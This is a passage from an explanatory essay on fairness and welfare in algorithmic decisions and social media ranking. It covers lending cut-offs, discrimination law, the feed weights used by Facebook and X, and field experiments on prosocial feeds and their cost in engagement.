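These studies mostly measure who gets a place, a view or a recommendation, but an early gain in these can later become a loss. Liu, Dean and colleagues gave the standard example in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Suppose the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default.

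| Chance of repaying | Average change in credit score | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −15 | −1 |

A lender interested only in profit sets its cut-off at 80%. If a planner's weight lowers the cut-off for a disadvantaged group to 70%, the extra borrowers gain on average. If a larger weight or a strict parity rule lowers it to 60%, the borrowers just above the cut-off end up with worse scores and will find it harder to borrow next time. Liu and colleagues prove that common parity rules can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or reduce it.

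The researchers point out that the warning is weaker if the lender underestimates the group's chance of repaying. If borrowers with a predicted chance of 60% really have a 75% chance, the same loans raise their scores by about 19 points on average. The model also covers only one round of lending and leaves out what borrowers buy with the money, such as a car to get to work. In practice, the objective should give weight to what happens to borrowers after they get a loan, instead of counting approvals.

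### People who respond to the score

People also change their behaviour when they know how a system will judge them. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, distinguish three goals for a decision-maker in this situation: predicting accurately, encouraging people to improve their real qualifications, and not underestimating anyone. They prove that one model can be optimal for all three only under restrictive conditions. For instance, a college might encourage applicants to study more by scoring them slightly too low, but that would be unfair to those who were already qualified.

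Lowering a cut-off can reduce effort, as many people worry, but it can also increase it. Suppose studying raises an applicant's score by 10 points, and people study only if it will get them in. With a cut-off of 70, those who would otherwise score between 60 and 69 study. If the cut-off drops to 60, they no longer need to, but those who would score between 50 and 59 now have a reason to study. The change in total effort depends on how many people are in each range. Effort is most likely to rise in a group whose members were mostly too far below the old cut-off for studying to get them in.

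People may also raise their scores without improving anything. The new target in the healthcare case relies on recorded illnesses, so a clinic could get more of its patients into the programme by recording more diagnoses. Laboratory results are harder to inflate. A planner can also retrain the model as behaviour changes, though Xie and Zhang recommend accounting for people's responses from the start, with an objective that balances all three goals.

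### Biased records

Better targets can still contain bias. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded illnesses as well as lower costs, so even a model that predicts illness may underestimate people with poor access to care. Blood tests and blood pressure readings in the hospital data gave some reassurance, since they also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score, but these results exist only for patients who had been tested.

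In Johnson County, the measured outcome was being booked into jail, which depends on both the police and the person. If officers arrest Black residents more readily for the same behaviour, equalising recall will direct more mental health outreach to Black residents than their behaviour alone would justify. Few people would object to the extra outreach, but they should object if a judge used the same scores to decide who stays in jail.

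More data can make this problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when a model is trained to predict a stand-in for the real outcome, leaving out some information can make it better at predicting the real outcome. For example, a person's address may help to predict arrest mainly because police patrol some areas more heavily. Removing it makes the model worse at predicting arrest but can make it better at predicting crime. But as with the tutors' reports in the nursing-course example, the size of the bias cannot be measured from the records alone.

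### Equality by making one group worse off

Philosophers call it levelling down when a policy achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. The hair-product ad came close to this or went further, since both groups saw it less in most of the comparisons. The risk is greatest where a company can shrink the total, as it can with ads or loans. It is much smaller where the number of places is fixed, as in the programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, because a place that one group loses goes to another.

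A floor can prevent most levelling down, and Imana and colleagues recommend one that bars the system from reducing the number of views an ad receives. They also tested a simple alternative, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups in advance. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so much of the loss came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of equality.

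Losing some of the audience may still be acceptable for housing ads, though it would be hard to justify on the same grounds for hair products. If skewed housing ads help to keep neighbourhoods segregated, the segregation also harms people who never see the ads, and a planner might reasonably give up 10% of an ad's audience to prevent it.

### What US law allows

American law treats these methods very differently, even when they produce similar results. The method it restricts most tightly is the one economists usually recommend, a separate cut-off for each group. Since 1991, it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, sex, religion or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race or sex, and public bodies need a compelling reason to classify people by race.

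San Jose could therefore probably use different cut-offs for richer and poorer neighbourhoods, because income is not a protected characteristic. Johnson County would take a serious legal risk if it used different cut-offs for Black and White residents, however small the loss of accuracy. Changing what a model predicts is legally much safer, since the healthcare models did not use race.

Meta's system falls between the two. The part that adjusts bids does not receive individuals' race or gender, but it responds to measurements of both across the audience. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as if it had used these characteristics directly. The Justice Department accepted this approach in 2022, but a court might not if someone outside the settlement sued.

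The other main branch of the law covers disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. A company can usually defend such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate need, unless there is a less discriminatory way to meet that need. This exception is the legal reason to search for alternative models, but no federal law specifies how much accuracy a company must give up for one.

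The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact regulation. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its lending rules, and a month later the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The housing department began to withdraw its own rule in January 2026.

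Agencies can't repeal statutes, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too, so people can still sue employers and landlords. The law on lending is less certain, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. States can also act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did in July 2025 when it reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that its models had disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

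Colorado had planned to go further with a 2024 AI law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. The state replaced that law before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law, signed on 14 May 2026, removes that duty and applies from 1 January 2027.

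The remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that companies no longer have to assess their systems' effects every year, but must keep records and tell people when AI is involved in an important decision. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that developers and the companies using their systems cannot shift responsibility for discrimination to each other by contract. That should make both more careful, though protection against discrimination depends mainly on existing discrimination law.

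Even this law may start late. As of June 2026, LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement while it considered a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company, xAI, and that a federal challenge was also possible. An explanation of a refusal can help an applicant correct a mistake, but it will rarely show that the model refuses one group more often than another, because that requires data on many applicants.

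### How EU law differs

European law also recognizes disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. In principle, this gives lenders less freedom than the American rules do, since a slightly more accurate model may not be "necessary" if a fairer one predicts almost as well. European law also restricts the direct use of protected characteristics. A 2011 court ruling barred insurers from charging men and women different prices because of their sex.

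EU law gives somewhat more room for measures that favour disadvantaged groups. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are under-represented, as long as the preference is not automatic. A fixed weight that always decides such cases would probably violate that condition.

The greater obstacle in Europe is often a lack of data. Privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity, so a company may be unable to tell whether its model harms a minority. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems when processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. American lenders have a similar problem because they generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages. They usually estimate it from names and addresses, which can reveal a large gap between groups but is less reliable for measuring a small one.

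## Changing what a feed is rewarded for: field experiments

Meta made its ranking of housing ads fairer by adding a multiplier. A social media feed offers many more places to intervene, because its score usually combines a dozen or more weights, any of which the company can change. Researchers have tested alternative rankings on thousands of people's real feeds, and the results give some evidence of what such changes do for users and what the platform loses.

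### How a feed scores a post

A model predicts how likely a particular user is to take each of several actions on seeing a post, such as liking it, replying, sharing it or looking at it for a long time. The feed then combines these predictions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,p_a.$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $a$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Posts with the highest scores generally come first, so the weights largely define the feed's reward.

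In 2018, Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions". It wanted people to talk to their friends instead of passively watching videos, because it expected that to be better for them. According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. But people also comment when they are angry. The newspaper reported that Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties had turned towards outrage because it now did better in the feed.

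Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes the weights Twitter published in 2023 as very similar to Facebook's. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that a later release of X's code appeared to leave the weights out. On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it was using. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. The weights on negative reactions are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post.

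Suppose a user could see either a photo of a friend's dog or a post insulting a politician, and only three actions matter.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the dog photo | Chance for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Score | | 0.057 | 0.140 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it and three times as likely to press "not interested". If the weight on replies were below about 2.9, the dog photo would rank first.

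News articles often present the weights as points for each action. For example, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a reply as worth about 5 points. Some readers even concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a correction to the code the next day. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Predicted reports therefore typically subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that rare actions need large weights to affect the score, so the size of a weight alone is little evidence of how much X cares about an action.

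X also changes the weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the release from early December 2026, the X user Mick puts the weight on a like at 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" at −55.72, after four increases since August. The weight on likes has risen faster, so a predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 predicted likes, down from 86 in August.

The December code also checks whether a post is labelled as pushing people to reply, share or click. A post labelled as pushing for replies is supposed to get no points for them. In the example, the insult would then score −0.110 and fall below the dog photo. Mick could not confirm that the rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

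X may soon give more weight to time as well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that the company is developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. That could help long posts that are worth reading, but in the two-selves model, longer viewing misleads the platform.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent test of alternative feeds, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Each time a feed loaded, a browser extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The researchers tested weights on what posts contain, such as compassion or insults, as well as changes to which posts people saw.

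The analysis covers 9,386 people randomly assigned to the platforms' normal rankings or one of five alternatives. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around a presidential election. Three of the alternatives came from a competition between research teams, and the organisers chose the other two.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
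| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model judged valuable to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

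Polarisation here means affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers measured it with ratings of each party from 0 to 100 and questions about having friends in each party. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between the two ratings shrank by about 1.5 points. In the United States, this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the researchers describe the change as reversing two and a half years of growth, which is accurate but sounds more impressive than 1.5 points out of 100.

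Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. This counts as an improvement on the index, but it resembles levelling down, and not everyone would call it a benefit. More encouragingly, answers to a separate question about whether most people can be trusted moved 1.7 points out of 100 towards trust. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, even among people who received extra news.

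People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The questions asked whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may be somewhat depressing, and acknowledges that the teams did little user testing beforehand.

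A platform that ranked posts only by users' satisfaction might therefore reject these changes. Lower polarisation mostly benefits other people, so a planner could accept slightly worse experiences in exchange for it. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and toxic ones down looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experiences. However, the experiment was too small to show that it was better than the other four rankings.

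### How much the result can bear

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. The researchers had planned for as many as 12,000 to finish. They found no significant difference in drop-out between the groups, and the results were similar when they included everyone who had stayed for two days, or only those who had stayed for two weeks. This makes the comparison between groups more believable, but the people who left might still have responded differently, since those who keep a research tool in their browser for months may be unusually patient with a changed feed.

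People also had the new rankings for less than six months before the final survey in January. The two rankings that only reordered posts began on 6 September, a little over four months before the survey. Diverse Approval began in October, and didn't start on Facebook until the 21st.

The effect on polarisation passed the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would still pass 40% of the time. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and a few earlier experiments found effects of similar size. A small real effect is the most likely explanation, but its exact size is uncertain.

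The extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too low, because participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones. They also expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, since journalists and politicians would adapt their posts to it. They did adapt when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, although for the worse.

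### Was there no loss of engagement?

According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement". Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, but adds that the average across all three stayed constant. But the published figures add up to a loss of about 15 seconds a day for someone who used all three and responded in the average way.

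These changes could be a notable share of people's time on the sites, because people may not have used them on a computer for very long. In the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts, a loss of 1.3 minutes was 9% of time on Facebook. If use was similar here, 0.37 minutes would be about 2.6%. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so it would notice even a 1% loss. The effect on total use is also uncertain, because someone who found the altered feed dull on a computer could have opened the normal one on a phone, and the extension would have recorded only the drop in computer use.

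The subtitle is therefore fair for X but not for Facebook. The abstract makes the more careful claim that such content need not conflict with a business model based on engagement.

Nobody knows why use of X rose. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that the new rankings came as a relief. The decline in reported experiences makes this less likely, unless X was an exception. A simpler possibility is that X's original ranking did not maximise time spent on the platform, because a score built largely from replies, likes and reposts can favour posts that people react to quickly and then leave.

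Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier between what is good for business and what is good for society. The result for X supports this if more time on the platform is good for business and polarisation is the only social concern. The support is less clear if users' experiences also count, since users may wish they had ended a longer visit sooner.

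### Why other experiments found different effects

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. In separate experiments, they showed posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources and removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The chronological feed did substantially reduce the time people spent on the platforms.

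The project's explanation is that those experiments tested the wrong changes. A chronological feed doesn't select for constructive posts, and seeing more posts from the other side may not help if they are hostile. This is reasonable, but the null results may also be compatible with the new ones, because an experiment can easily miss a difference as small as 0.03 SD. Detecting it reliably with a simple comparison takes about 17,000 people in each group, though surveying people beforehand can reduce that number.

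Piccardi and co-authors (2025) targeted hostility more directly. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes down some X users' feeds. Those users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2.1 points out of 100. When the researchers moved such posts up instead, feelings cooled by a similar amount. The 1.5 points in the Challenge combine feeling warmer towards one party with feeling cooler towards the other, so comparing the two figures directly makes Piccardi's effect look smaller than it is. But the experiment was short, and the effect may fade as people get used to the feed.

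### Letting users choose the weights

Ranking feeds to change people's political feelings raises an objection about who gets to decide. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users decide. A language model labels the values each post expresses, from the same list of 19 used in the study of value mismatch on X. Users give each value a positive or negative weight, and the feed ranks posts by the weighted sum. For example, a user could raise the weight on caring and lower the weight on dominance.

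In two experiments, the researchers showed participants two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by their values and one by engagement, and asked them to tell which was which. In one experiment, with 141 participants, the weights came from a questionnaire about personal values. In the other, 250 participants could adjust the weights and watch their feed change before the comparison.

They could do so, but less well when the weights combined more values, though this decline levelled off. The new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 across 188 feeds.

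Recognising a feed is a much weaker test than being better off after a year of using it. User-set weights also don't address externalities, because someone who enjoys watching opponents humiliated can ask for more of it. The approach seems most useful for narrowing the gap between what people click on and what they want, and for people willing to adjust their settings. Members of the Challenge team are building open-source tools to bring prosocial feeds to Bluesky, a smaller network where users can already choose between rankings. This work will show whether people pick such feeds when nobody assigns them.

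### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Changing what a feed shows without changing its reward can backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that wanted people to stop watching so late. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave extra ranking points between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed.

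Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% during the campaign week. The increase lasted several weeks after the extra points ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign that some users liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown these users such videos before, so it had little data on whether they would like them. The reminders forced it to try the videos on them. When these users responded, it recommended more celebrity content, and it continued to do so after the campaign. Besbes and colleagues' platform learns in much the same way, by trying niche items on everyone to find the enthusiasts.

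Some users may have benefited from videos that suited them better. But data from a campaign to help people sleep trained a system that is rewarded when they stay up, and a test of whether viewers remembered the message would not have detected this. The same could happen with the pauses that Meta has to introduce for teenagers. An auditor who measures only whether people stop during a pause will not notice a feed that learns to bring them back afterwards.

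### Surveys and quality signals

Platforms have long used measures other than clicks to judge quality. YouTube began rewarding watch time in 2012 because people were clicking on videos they did not want to watch. Goodrow (2021), an engineering executive at the company, reports that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

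The score can include a predicted survey answer, just as it includes other predicted actions. Suppose the user in the earlier example has an 80% chance of calling the dog photo worth their time, and a 40% chance of saying the same about the insult. Any weight above about 0.21 on that answer puts the dog photo first. The weight can be small because these probabilities are much larger than those of a reply or a report.

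A platform can also remove a harmful signal without reducing user activity. Facebook once gave its angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company cut this weight to zero in September 2020, after its data scientists linked the reaction to misinformation and toxic posts. Users then saw less misinformation and fewer disturbing posts, and their activity did not fall.

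In other cases, engagement has fallen and then recovered. Meta's data scientists described an experiment in 2022 in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. Their visits dropped at first but recovered over about a year, and they ended up using the app more. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Suppose a change reduces use by 1% for three months and then raises it by 0.5%. The company makes up the lost use nine months after the change, but if it relied on a two-week trial, it would see only the drop and abandon the idea.

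These accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise changes that permanently lost users, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

Surveys can also favour the wrong posts. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which 1,000 Americans gave their opinions before and after reading feeds of three posts, chosen in different ways. Posts popular with a reader's own political side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other selection, but readers rated those feeds as more insightful. Posts that both sides approved of sometimes increased agreement, and posts selected for accuracy improved factual judgements. Three-post feeds in an online study differ greatly from a real feed, but the result suggests that a quality score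 should include something besides readers' own opinions of the posts.

### What a welfare requirement would cost

The experiments suggest that platforms would lose little under a mild requirement. We would expect this because when a company has set its weights to maximise use, a small change to them reduces use by very little, just as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. The loss grows roughly with the square of the change. If a small shift in the weights reduces use by 0.5%, a shift twice as large reduces it by about 2%, and one four times as large by about 8%. The benefits probably grow more evenly, so the first small shift should bring the most benefit relative to the use lost.

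For the same reason, experiments that reduced use only slightly don't show that a demanding rule would do the same. The largest drop was in Kalra's experiment, where random posts cut use of an Indian video app by 35%.

Each large platform could lose less under a rule that covers all of them than by acting alone, since users would have fewer unregulated feeds to switch to. The rule would also let companies wait to recover their losses without worrying that a rival will take their users.

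The choice of measure may matter more than the cost. A floor on users' reported experiences could have blocked two of the Challenge's rankings, while a limit on polarisation would have favoured them. Regulating the weights directly looks less promising because platforms adjust them frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out. X changed one weight four times in under four months.

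A regulator could instead require each large platform to keep a random group of users on an alternative ranking for at least six months, on phones as well as computers. The platform would report how much these people use it, what they say about it the next day and how many leave. This would measure the shadow price of a welfare floor directly and show whether an early loss of engagement lasts.
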